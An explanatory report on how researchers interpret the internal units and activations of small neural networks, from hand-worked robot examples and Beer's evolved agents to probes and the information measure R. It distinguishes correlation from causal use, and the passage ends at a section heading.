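# Interpreting the internal representations of small neural networks, and testing whether they drive behaviour

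## Small networks and what it means to give their parts a meaning

An artificial neural network consists of connected units, each of which holds one number at a time and computes it from the numbers of the units connected to it. Researchers who look inside a working network often give its parts a meaning. They might say that one unit represents the light on the left, or that a pattern of activity represents a place in a room. Neuroscientists describe recorded nerve cells in much the same way. Only some of the parts described this way drive behaviour. Finding out which ones do takes experiments, and researchers can carry out nearly all of these experiments on small networks, which have from a few units to a few dozen.

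### A network worked out by hand

For example, a wheeled robot might have a light sensor on each side and one output that steers it. The robot turns left when the output is above 0.5 and right when it is below 0.5. A layer of three units, A, B and C, sits between the sensors and the output. It is called hidden because its units are neither sensors nor outputs. Each connection multiplies the value passing along it by a number called its weight. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called its bias, then applies the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the unit's activation. The weights below are invented round numbers, and every bias is zero.

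| Hidden unit | Weight from left sensor | Weight from right sensor | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Suppose the left sensor reads 0.9 and the right one reads 0.4. Unit A receives 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.4 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.881. B has the same incoming weights, so it has the same activation. C has no inputs, so its activation is always σ(0) = 0.5. The output unit receives 4 × 0.881 + 0 × 0.881 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.52, which gives an activation of 0.821, and the robot turns left, towards the light. If the two readings are swapped, A falls to 0.119, the output falls to 0.179, and the robot turns right.

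Signals in this network run one way, from sensors to output, so the same readings always give the same output. A recurrent network also has feedback connections, which carry a unit's activation back to it, either directly or through other units. The network's past activity can then affect its present activity, so the same readings can lead to different outputs at different times.

### Two ways of finding the weights

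Most networks get their weights from gradient descent, and people rarely pick the weights of a useful network by hand. The experimenter defines an error, such as the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, and uses calculus to find its slope for each weight, which is how fast the error would change if only that weight changed slightly. Every weight then takes a small step down its slope, and the experimenter repeats the procedure over many examples. If the robot's output with the light on the left should be 1, the error is (1 − 0.821)² = 0.032, and the slope for the weight from A to the output is −0.046. With a step size of 1, that weight rises from 4 to 4.046 and the output from 0.821 to 0.827. The weight from B to the output has the same slope, because B has the same activation as A, so training would soon make the idle unit affect the steering too.

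Artificial evolution needs neither gradients nor a list of correct outputs. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) describe a simple version in *Artificial Evolution*. The experimenter starts with a population of candidate networks, each encoded as a string of symbols called its genome. A fitness function scores how well each candidate does the task, and candidates with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Offspring combine stretches of two parents' genomes, and mutation changes a few symbols at random. When there are enough offspring, they replace the old population. This completes one generation, and the process repeats.

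In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer (2003) studied a simulated agent whose controller, the network that turns its sensor readings into movement, had evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent's score over 24 trials depended only on how close it ended up to the circles and how far from the diamonds, so the network did not have to contain a circle detector or any other detector. Success also depended on luck. Seven of the fourteen evolutionary runs, which had different random starts and small changes of protocol, passed 90 per cent.

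In many network models, the experimenter decides beforehand what the inputs and outputs stand for, and learning or evolution only has to find a mapping between them. Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, contrast these models with evolved controllers, for which researchers specify the desired behaviour but very little about the mechanism. A researcher who later reports a representation inside such a controller has either discovered it or imposed it through interpretation.

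### Adding time

Beer's controller is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, the type that recurs throughout research on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulated agents and robots. Each of its N units obeys the equation

$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big) + I_i$$

Here sᵢ is the state of unit i, and dsᵢ/dt is the rate at which that state changes. A unit with a larger time constant τᵢ responds more slowly. The term −sᵢ is a leak, which pulls the state back towards zero when nothing else acts on it. The weight of the connection from unit j to unit i is wⱼᵢ, and the sum runs over all units, including i if it has a connection to itself. σ is the same logistic function as before, θⱼ is the bias of unit j, and the gain gⱼ determines how steeply the unit's output rises with its state. Iᵢ is external input,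 such as a sensor reading, and is zero for units without any. Unit j sends σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) along its connections. This output is between 0 and 1, whereas the state can take any value. Either number can be called "the activation", so it helps to check which one a graph shows.

A single unit can show what feedback adds. With a time constant of 1, a connection to itself of weight 8, a bias of −4, a gain of 1 and no input, the unit's state stops changing at three values: 0.17, 4 and 7.83. The middle value is unstable, so the state falls to 0.17 from just below 4 and rises to 7.83 from just above it. If the unit starts at 0.17 and receives an input of 6 for two units of time, its state passes 4. After the input ends, the state settles at 7.83 and stays there, so it still depends on an input that is no longer present at the sensors.

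The range of possible behaviour grows quickly as units are added. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a review, credits Beer with showing that two units are enough to produce steady states, endless cycles, and bistability, the two-way switch just described. The review also cites a proof by Funahashi and Nakamura that a sufficiently large CTRNN can approximate the finite-time behaviour of any smooth dynamical system as closely as desired. Because the equation rules out so little, knowing that a controller is a CTRNN gives almost no hint of how it does its task.

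### The loop through the world

The outputs of a network inside a robot affect its later inputs. When the light-seeking robot turns left, its readings might change from 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.6. Unit A then drops to 0.599 and the output to 0.597, so the robot turns more gently, which changes the next pair of readings. In Beer's agent, seven rays fan out from the body and register the distance to the falling object. Two motor units push in opposite directions. The difference between them sets the agent's sideways speed, and every movement shifts the object across the rays.

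Beer concludes that the behaviour arises from network, body and environment together and cannot properly be credited to any one of them. Even if one rejects that conclusion, the feedback loop between agent and environment makes correlations hard to interpret, because the behaviour can cause the network activity that correlates with it. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a paper for a course at MIT, Paul Fitzpatrick evolved an agent with the same architecture and task as Beer's. Its hidden units behaved very differently for circles and diamonds, but only late in the trial. Fitzpatrick found that these differences arose because the agent was by then either near the object or far from it, so they were results of catching or fleeing and could not have been the causes. If he had recorded only the end of the trial, he could easily have reported a circle detector.

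### Three claims in one sentence

"This unit represents X" can run together three claims:

1. The unit's activity correlates with X.
2. The unit's activity affects behaviour.
3. The unit's activity affects behaviour because it carries information about X.

The hand-built robot shows the difference between them. Here, X is the side on which the light is brighter. Silencing a unit means fixing its activation at zero. Swapping A means giving it the activation it would have had if the light had been on the other side.

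| Change to the network | Output, light on left | Output, light on right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.821 (turns left) | 0.179 (turns right) |
| B silenced | 0.821 (turns left) | 0.179 (turns right) |
| C silenced | 0.971 (turns left) | 0.617 (turns left) |
| A silenced | 0.119 (turns right) | 0.119 (turns right) |
| A swapped | 0.179 (turns right) | 0.821 (turns left) |

B tracks the light perfectly but has no effect on the steering. C never changes, so it cannot carry information, yet without it the robot turns left whatever the light does. Only A satisfies the third claim. The swap shows this, because exchanging A's activation makes the robot steer as if the light had changed sides, while exchanging C's would change nothing. Silencing does not distinguish A from C, since losing either one leaves a robot that always turns the same way.

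The third claim is that a network behaves as it does because some internal state carries the information that a researcher attributes to it. The rest of this report concerns whether that claim is true.

Much of the evidence offered for representation supports only the first claim. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, observe that experiments on neural systems typically correlate recorded activity with stimuli or behaviour, and that researchers commonly take the result to reveal a representation. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate the problem with the example of a person deciding whether to eat an apple. One brain area responds to ripeness and guides the decision. Its activity spills over into a second area that plays no part in judging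 ripeness. Recordings from the second area would predict both whether the apple is ripe and whether the person will eat it, so correlation with both X and the behaviour does not establish use. Pohl and colleagues regard a direct intervention on the neural response, with the stimulus and task unchanged, as particularly valuable evidence.

In Fitzpatrick's agent, the activation of each of the five hidden units correlated with the width of the falling object. When he perturbed each unit slightly at various moments, three of them hardly affected the agent's behaviour at any time. Perturbing either of the other two within a limited period could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. This shows that a unit can correlate with a feature while barely affecting behaviour, even in a network nobody built to have such units, but one agent in one student paper is not enough to estimate how common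 this is.

Even when an intervention shows that a state affects behaviour, it can remain unclear what the state represents. Unit A, for example, responds to the difference between two sensor readings. That difference tracks the lamp's position in a room with one lamp, but may not if the room also contains a mirror. The input property that a network actually responds to is called its cue, and it may differ from the property the researcher named. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, argues that demonstrating a state's causal role does not by itself settle what the state is about. Philosophers disagree over what else a state needs to count as a representation.

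### What small size offers, and what it does not

The third claim is easier to test in a small simulated network than in a brain, because the experimenter can record all the activity and intervene on any unit. Pohl and colleagues note that observation alone can never rule out unrecorded activity as the explanation for a correlation. Beer's controller has only seven sensory units, five hidden units and two motor units, and all their activity can be recorded. The five hidden units allow only 32 combinations of silenced and intact, so an experimenter can try them all. The sensors can also be manipulated individually. Fitzpatrick fed one sensor at a time the readings that the opposite shape would have produced, left the other six alone, and found that only two of the seven played a significant part in telling the shapes apart. In brains, as Baker, Lange and their co-authors point out, an intervention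 often affects a whole region.

Runs are also repeatable, at least in simulation. Fitzpatrick's runs had no noise, so any change in the agent's path after a kick was caused by the kick. Runs are less repeatable with physical robots and with networks that include randomness. Husbands and colleagues evolved controllers on a real camera-guided robot and added noise to every unit, so an experimenter has to repeat each trial and compare averages.

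Even small networks can be hard to interpret. Husbands and colleagues remark that insects and their relatives produce sophisticated behaviour with remarkably few nerve cells, whose dynamics are intricate. They add that human engineers design complex systems well when they can divide them into nearly insulated parts. Evolved systems need not be divided this way. In Beer's architecture, every sensory unit feeds every hidden unit and every hidden unit feeds every other, so a difference at one sensor spreads through the network almost immediately. How easily a network can be interpreted also depends on the type of unit. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) reports that evolved neural networks are hard to understand, whereas a deterministic Markov network, whose units are in effect logic gates, reduces to a set of logical functions.

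A meaning assigned to one connection in a network may have no counterpart in another network that does the same job. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, reports that recurrent networks trained on the same task end up with widely different weights, although their steady states are arranged similarly.

In *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about very simple machines, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg called this difficulty the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of the book that designing a mechanism from scratch is easier than working out how an existing one works. In a passage reproduced in Swarthmore's course handout *Lab 4* (2007), Braitenberg argues that behaviour alone can never show which mechanism produced it, because many different mechanisms behave identically, and that "when we analyze a mechanism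 we tend to over estimate its complexity."

Braitenberg had in mind an observer who cannot see inside the machine. Fitzpatrick could see inside the network, but still found it hard to analyse. He thought CTRNNs of more than two units were hard to analyse directly, so he first ran experiments on the agent's behaviour and used the results to decide where to look. He then tried to trace why one hidden unit started out slightly differently for the two shapes. After much effort, he could say only that the difference was associated with the object's width, as it was in every other unit.

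## Reading meaning from weights and activations

To learn what the parts of a network represent, researchers usually start by examining the network without changing it. They can look at the weights, which stay fixed after training, or the activations, which vary with the input. They then summarize these numbers and label the parts by comparing the summary with categories they already have, such as vowels or the left edge of a road.

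Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described an efficient way to calculate the slope of the error for every weight by working backwards from the output. They reported that hidden units trained this way come to represent important features of the task, but researchers still had to work out which features.

### Weights

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same structure, with twelve people in each, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. The network had to complete statements about how these people were related. For example, given Colin and "has aunt", it had to switch on the output units for both of Colin's aunts. The input layer had 24 units for people and 12 for relationships, and one unit in each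 group was on at a time. The person units fed a group of six hidden units, and the relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a layer of 12, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one per person.

Hinton drew the weights from the 24 person units to each of the first six hidden units as rectangles, white for positive and black for negative, with larger areas for larger weights. The English people were in the top row and their Italian counterparts directly beneath. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 separated the generations, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and unit 6 separated the two branches of each family. None of the six coded for the person's sex. Hinton's explanation was that words like "aunt" and "nephew" already fix the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One of the six hidden units for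 relationships only predicted the sex of the answer.

For this layer, the weight diagram gives the same information as recorded activations. Only one person unit is on at a time, so a hidden unit's input is the weight from that person plus a constant, and its 24 weights give its activation for all 24 people. The weights therefore establish which people switch a unit on. Calling unit 1 "nationality" is a further interpretation. The network received no names or countries, only two sets of twelve people with no relationships between the sets, and unit 1 distinguishes the sets. Hinton recognised this difficulty and suggested that one can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that its activity means a person is old. This avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means.

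The diagram also doesn't show what the later layers do with the information. Hinton's evidence on this is how well the network generalised. He trained it on 100 of the 104 relationships in the trees and tested it on the other four, then repeated this from different random starting weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. He concluded that the structure the network had extracted agreed with the structure people attribute to the families. That seems reasonable for the network as a whole, although eight test answers are not many. The results do not show that any particular unit, such as the one for generation, was responsible for the right answers.

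To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton also shrank each one by 0.2 per cent after every training step, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. This weight decay favours a small sum of squared weights, and two weights of w/2 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of w (w²/2 against w²). As a result, two units sometimes perform the same function and have the same label in the diagram.

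Weight diagrams are harder to interpret when many inputs are active at once. ALVINN, a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University, had 1,217 input units. Of these, 960 were for a 30 × 32 camera image, 256 were for an 8 × 32 image from a laser range finder, and one was for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs, 45 of them for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded area at half a metre per second.

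Pomerleau displayed the weights into a hidden unit as a picture, arranged in the shape of the camera image. In a network trained on roads of one width, the picture for a typical unit contained two light roads, one slightly left of centre and one slightly right. The unit's outgoing weights correspondingly supported a slight left turn and a slight right turn. Pomerleau described the units in this network as filters for one to three roads. When he trained the network on roads of widely varying width, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road. It supported many steering directions, because the correct direction for an edge in a given place depends on the road's width.

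Such a picture shows roughly which image would excite the unit most, but the network may never receive that image. ALVINN's input, for example, normally contained only one road. Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN* describes a unit of the first kind more carefully, as excited by roads slightly left or right of centre. That unit alone cannot determine which way to turn, so steering depends on several active units together.

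Weights can also have a plausible interpretation but little effect on behaviour. The range-finder weights fitted the two-road interpretation well, since obstacles at the sides raised the unit's activation and obstacles in the middle, where the roads would be, lowered it. Yet when Pomerleau replaced the range-finder image with a constant, obstacle-free one, the driving did not get noticeably worse. The range-finder weights were smaller than the camera weights, which hinted at this result, but only the substitution showed that the network could follow the road without range-finder information. Pomerleau expected the range-finder weights to matter much more off-road.

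Shultz and Elman thought that weight diagrams occasionally yield interesting insights, but that often the most notable thing about them is how complex the weights are and how much they vary between networks that learned the same problem.

### The activity of single units

An experimenter can instead vary one property of the input and record a unit's activation. A plot of the unit's average activation against that property is called a tuning curve, and neuroscientists make the same plots for nerve cells. When the light in front of the hand-built robot moves from right to left, unit A's activation rises from 0.119 through 0.5 to 0.881, so A appears to be a unit for the light's direction. If the light stays on the left and the experimenter dims it, the readings fall from 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.45 and 0.2. A's activation then falls from 0.881 to σ(1) = 0.731, and the new curve makes A look like a unit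 for brightness.

Both curves are accurate and can be used to predict how A will respond to similar inputs. But the experimenter chose which property to plot on the horizontal axis, and neither curve shows that the difference between the two readings would have fitted A's responses better. The same limitation applies when the axis is the agent's position in a room and the unit looks like a place cell, a nerve cell that is active when an animal is in a particular spot.

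Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, started from the activations instead of a chosen property. They trained a network to identify the type of a logic problem and whether it was valid. For each hidden unit, they plotted one dot per training problem, using the unit's activation as the horizontal position and a random vertical position to keep the dots from covering one another. The dots gathered into distinct bands, and the researchers could interpret almost all of them.

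To interpret a band, one looks for properties shared by all the inputs whose dots fall in it. The hidden units in this study were value units, whose activation follows a bell-shaped curve such as G(x) = e^(−πx²), where x is the summed input. A hypothetical value unit might have three inputs p, q and r, each either 0 or 1, with weights 0.5, −0.5 and 0. If p and q are equal, x is 0 and the activation is 1. If they differ, x is 0.5 or −0.5 and the activation is 0.456. A plot of all eight possible inputs therefore has two bands, and p and q are equal for every input in the band at 1.

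A label found in this way holds for every input in the band, whereas a tuning curve gives averages. However, the label still depends on the training set. If r were 1 in every training example where p and q match, then r = 1 would also hold throughout the band, even though the unit's weight from r is zero. The method works specifically with value units, so the five-step recipe in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* starts with training a network of them.

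Berkeley concluded from such bands that the parts of a neural network are more like symbols, the discrete items of logic and ordinary computer programs, than one might expect. Piercey and Dawson call this conclusion premature in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*. In coarse coding, each unit responds to a broad class of inputs, and only the combination of several units picks out an answer. A unit can then have a clear label that explains very little of how the network reaches its answers. A clear label also doesn't make a unit important. When researchers at DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image-recognition networks, the easily interpretable ones mattered no more than the others.

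### Comparing activity with and without a stimulus

Inspecting hidden units one at a time becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. *Explaining the Neuroevolution of Fighting Creatures Through Virtual fMRI*, by Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen, describes an automated way to label the hidden units of simulated creatures that evolved to fight one another. The method is named after functional magnetic resonance imaging, which neuroscientists use to compare a person's brain activity in different conditions. The creatures had eyes, ears, touch sensors and movable arms. Evolution produced 192 champions, whose controllers had between 0 and 340 hidden units.

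The experimenters pinned a champion in the centre of an empty arena and swung it from side to side. They applied a stimulus, such as a touch on the body, for 100 time steps, removed it for 100, and repeated this cycle three times. This gave 300 activations with the stimulus and 300 without for each hidden unit. To decide whether a unit had responded, they used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in the other. They then grouped units that responded to the same stimuli into a module, wherever the units were in the network, and gave it a name such as Health or Ally. About half of the champions had at least one module for touch, pain or damage, and somewhat more than half had at least one for the sight of another creature.

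Each module is named after the change in input that its units reacted to under test conditions. The visual tests alternated between another creature and an empty arena, so a unit could be labelled Ally without distinguishing allies from opponents. In one champion, the Ally module became more active when three cells of the creature's eye detected an opponent's forearm. Godin-Dubois and colleagues interpret this activity as range-finding, based on how much of the eye the forearm covered. A unit can also be placed only in the Ally module because its response to allies just passed the statistical threshold and its response to opponents just missed it, which is poor evidence that the two responses differ. The test results also call for caution because successive activations of a unit are rarely independent, so 300 time steps from three exposures provide far less evidence than 300 independent observations.

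Another champion had a Health module, whose units reacted when the experimenters cut the creature's health to 10 per cent. The module had no direct connection to the outputs, so it could influence movement only through other units. In this champion's own fights, no opponent ever hit its main body. Godin-Dubois and colleagues see this as an advantage of controlled tests, which can uncover functions that a creature no longer uses. But the lack of hits is an equally good reason not to explain the creature's present behaviour by its Health module.

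The closest link to behaviour came from a champion with a module that responded to both damage and touch. The researchers saw the module's activity dip several times during a fight. The third large dip coincided with a drastic change in the left motor and elbow outputs, to which the module connected directly, and the creature turned and fled. They concluded that the module triggered the flight. That may well be right, but the blows that lowered the module's activity also affected other units, and a recording alone cannot separate the module's influence from that of the other units.

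### Patterns across many units

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, a network that learns to convert written English into speech. What it learned about pronunciation was spread over many units, so it made sense to look for structure in the whole pattern of hidden activations. A pattern over n units is a list of n numbers, which defines a point in n-dimensional space.

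Hierarchical cluster analysis groups such points by distance. The analyst usually begins by averaging the patterns for each item, such as all occurrences of a letter with a particular sound. The two closest items then form a cluster, and merging continues with the next closest pair until all the items belong to a single tree. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* applied this method and factor analysis to NETtalk's hidden units. The main division was between vowels and consonants.

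A tree of this kind shows which inputs produce similar hidden patterns, but not why. NETtalk had to output descriptions of sounds, and the descriptions of two vowels have more in common than those of a vowel and a consonant. Inputs that require similar outputs will often produce similar hidden activations. A division that the experimenter built into the output code can therefore be mistaken for one that the network learned on its own.

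In *Finding Structure in Time*, Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in simple sentences. Each word had its own input and output unit, so the coding made no two words more alike than any other two. Elman averaged the hidden patterns for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the averages. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs and, among the nouns, animate things from inanimate ones. The coding contained none of these distinctions, so they must have come from the order of words in the sentences.

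This is good evidence that the network's activity reflected grammatical categories, but it does not show that the network stores a category of nouns and retrieves it. Words with similar continuations need similar hidden patterns if the network is to predict well, and that could fully explain the cluster. The averages are also the analyst's creation. The network may never be in the average state, because the hidden pattern for a word changes with the words before it.

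Elman later studied longer sentences with embedded clauses and used principal component analysis to examine them. This method finds the direction in activation space along which the patterns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Elman plotted the hidden state along a few of these directions after each word, so that each sentence formed a path. He could then compare the paths of two sentences that differed in a single respect, such as whether the subject was singular or plural.

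A direction along which activations vary a lot may have little effect on behaviour. In the hand-built robot, A and B always have the same activation and C never changes, so all the activation patterns lie on one line. The first principal component accounts for all the variation, and A and B contribute equally to it, although B has no effect on the steering.

Shultz and Elman dealt with this by analysing contributions instead of activations. A unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight to an output. B's weight to the output is zero, so its contribution is always zero. Analysing contributions works better for networks like this one, but it covers only direct connections to the outputs. In a recurrent network, a unit without such a connection can still affect behaviour through other units.

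### Probes

Cluster and component analysis leave the labelling until the end. A probe starts with the label. It is a separate model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from the network's activations. The researcher runs the network and records, at each moment t, the hidden activations hₜ and the true value yₜ of the property. The simplest probe is linear and predicts Whₜ + b. Fitting it means finding the matrix W and the constant b that minimise

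$$\sum_t \lVert y_t - (W h_t + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second term, which turns ordinary regression into ridge regression, penalises large probe weights so that the probe is less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network's own weights do not change. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on recordings left out of the fitting.

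High accuracy means that, in the conditions sampled, the activations carried enough information for this kind of model to recover the property. How much a given accuracy matters depends on the baseline. If the light is on the left 90 per cent of the time, a probe that always answers "left" is right 90 per cent of the time. The hidden units may also just be passing on information that is already in the current sensor readings. A measure called R accounts for this second possibility by counting only the information about the environment that internal states carry beyond what is in those readings.

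The result also depends on the type of probe. Suppose two units are each either 0 or 1, and the property is whether they differ. A linear probe with a threshold gets at most three of the four combinations right. A small non-linear network can get all four right, but it does so by comparing the units itself, which the probed network may never do, and this is a good argument for simple probes.

Even a simple probe can find information that the network never uses. A linear probe that reads only the robot's idle unit B predicts which side the light is on without error. The fitting procedure cannot prevent this, because it uses only the activations and the chosen property, not the network's outgoing weights or behaviour.

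Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied simulated foragers. Each agent moved around a grid of 96 × 96 squares, saw only the 9 × 11 squares around it, and had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Its controller was a recurrent network of 512 units, trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The researchers fitted ridge-regression probes to the first 75 per cent of each episode and tested them on the rest. From the current hidden state, the probes could predict better than chance the agent's position, relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as support for the view that the agents have long-range memory and can plan, although they have no explicit model of the world.

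The result for position is less surprising than it sounds, because the network was trained to output the agent's own position relative to the start as well as to earn reward. When the researchers removed this second objective, the probes did no better than chance, so reward alone did not lead the network to encode position in a form that these probes could read.

Being able to predict the agent's future position does not establish planning either. The speed and direction of a rolling ball predict where it will be in a few seconds, even though the ball has no plan. An agent that usually completes a route once it has started will also have a predictable future position. The researchers calculated chance from the agent's average displacement, which does not account for such habits. Probes for position relative to the agent's own body stayed at chance. This is weak evidence that the information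 was absent, because a linear probe misses information that only a non-linear probe could extract.

Two further results bear on whether the agents used the position information. The researchers removed connections from some agents during training, aiming to remove 90 per cent. Position became somewhat easier to decode from these networks, but the agents foraged only about as well as the others. Agents trained without the position objective did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. This could be because agents trained with the objective navigated by the decoded position, or because the objective improved their learning in some other way, since agents trained with and without it differ throughout their weights. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to alter the position information inside a trained agent and observe where the agent goes.

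## Measuring what internal states hold beyond the senses

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Lars Marstaller, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami proposed R, a measure of the information that internal states hold beyond the current sensor readings. An experimenter can calculate R without training a probe, by counting how often each combination of states occurs. This is practical in a network with a dozen or so on-off units.

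### Entropy and mutual information

R is built from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

If a light is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, its position has an entropy of 1 bit. If it appears on the left 90 per cent of the time, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing "left" is usually correct.

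Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X:Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If X is a fair bit and Y copies it, the pair has two equally likely states, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If X and Y are independent fair bits, the pair has four equally likely states and an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is 0. The formula gives the same result when X and Y are swapped, so it can't show which variable influences the other, or whether either does.

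### Allowing for the sensors

Let E be the state of the environment, M the agent's internal state and S its current sensor readings. Then

$$R = I(E:M\,|\,S) = H(E\,|\,S) - H(E\,|\,S,M)$$

The vertical bar means "given". H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment given the sensor readings, and H(E|S,M) is the uncertainty given both the sensor readings and the internal state. R is the first minus the second.

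Marstaller and colleagues justify the condition on S with the example of a digital camera. The camera's internal state closely matches the scene, but its light sensor completely determines that state, and they do not want to call such a copy a representation. They want to measure internal states that can stand in for something the sensors no longer register.

For example, suppose a lamp flashes on the left or the right. E is the side of the flash, M is one hidden unit that is on or off, and S is a single sensor reading taken afterwards. In every row of this table, each variable is equally likely to take either of its two values.

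| Case | I(E:M) | R |
|---|---|---|
| M copies E, and S is independent of E | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| M and S both copy E | 1 bit | 0 |
| S is independent of E, and M is on only when E and S differ | 0 | 1 bit |

In the first row, the sensor reading leaves it completely uncertain which side the flash was on, and M determines the side. In the second row, the sensor reading already determines the side, so M adds no information.

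If M in the first row had no outgoing connections, it would still copy E, so R would still be 1 bit, but M could not affect anything the agent does. By contrast, unit A in the hand-built robot steers the robot, but its R is 0 because the current readings completely determine its activation.

In the third row, M alone is no help in guessing E, but M and S together determine it, so "subtracting" the sensor information can increase the total. R can also be written as I(E:M) − I(E:M:S), where the last term is the information that all three variables share, here −1. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) reports that this term is mostly negative. R therefore usually exceeds the plain mutual information, I(E:M), by including information about E that M provides only in combination with S.

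R excludes only the information in the present sensor readings. If someone turns the camera towards a blank wall, the picture still in its memory gives a positive R for the previous scene. Marstaller and colleagues say that what a system represents depends on its goals, which would rule the camera out, but the formula doesn't include goals.

### Evolving agents that catch blocks

Marstaller and colleagues tried the measure on a variant of Beer's task. The agent moved along the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid whose left and right edges joined. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right by one square per step. The agent had to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. It had four upward-facing sensors with a two-square gap in the middle. Five of the eight possible patterns of readings did not reveal the block's size. Marstaller and colleagues say the agent could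 succeed only by comparing readings from at least two moments, though they do not show the data behind this claim.

The experiment used two types of evolved controller, each with four sensors, ten hidden units and two output units. One was a neural network in which each unit applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Both its wiring and its weights could evolve. The other was a Markov Brain, in which every unit is on or off and logic gates set the units' next states. Each gate reads up to four units and writes to up to four. Each type had 200 evolutionary runs of 10,000 generations, with 100 candidates per generation.

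To calculate R, the experimenters recorded the controller's units and the world over all 80 starting conditions. M covered the hidden and output units. E consisted of four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the agent's left or right, whether it was large or small, and which way it was moving. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects what they considered important. The first fact cannot add to R at a given moment, because the sensor readings at that moment already determine it.

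Random, unevolved networks of the two types had similar scores and similar R. Average performance and R rose over the generations in both types, but rose more in the Markov Brains. By the end, 18 of the 200 Markov Brains made the right decision in all 80 conditions, while the best neural networks got 77 right. Final Markov Brains with a higher R tended to perform better (a rank correlation of 0.55), but there was no significant relationship among the final neural networks (−0.10).

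Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R increases with fitness during evolution in both types of network. That is true of the averages, but any two quantities that rise over time will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Comparing the final agents avoids this problem, and in that comparison the relationship held for only one of the two types. In an earlier experiment with neural networks whose wiring was fixed, R stayed roughly constant while performance improved.

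Their explanation is that S-shaped units make it harder to form memories than arbitrary logic gates do. Part of the difference could also come from the measurement. Neural network activations ranged from −1 to 1, and the experimenters converted each to 0 or 1 depending on whether it was below zero. A unit that varied between 0.2 and 0.9 would therefore count as constant and holding no information. Marstaller and colleagues argue that this conversion doesn't bias R, but their argument concerns very fine divisions of the scale. A single cut can only lower R or leave it unchanged.

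They also measured how well the sensor readings at one step predicted the outputs at the next. In the Markov Brains, this predictability rose at first and then fell over the generations, while the outputs stayed about as varied as before. Since these controllers contained no randomness, the rest of the variation in the outputs must have come from the internal state. This is good evidence that the internal state as a whole affected behaviour, but it does not show which units were responsible or that the information R measures made the difference.

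R can also be calculated for one fact and one unit at a time. In a Markov Brain with a perfect score, some units mostly held information about a single fact, such as the block's direction, while others held information about several, and this pattern shifted as the network evolved. On average, internal states held more information about the world one step earlier than about the present, and more still about two steps earlier, but less about three. Marstaller and colleagues suggest this is because an agent needs two steps to detect which way a block is moving. But these comparisons all used the sensor readings from the present step, so a unit that only repeated an earlier reading would also have counted as holding information beyond the senses.

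### Localised and smeared information

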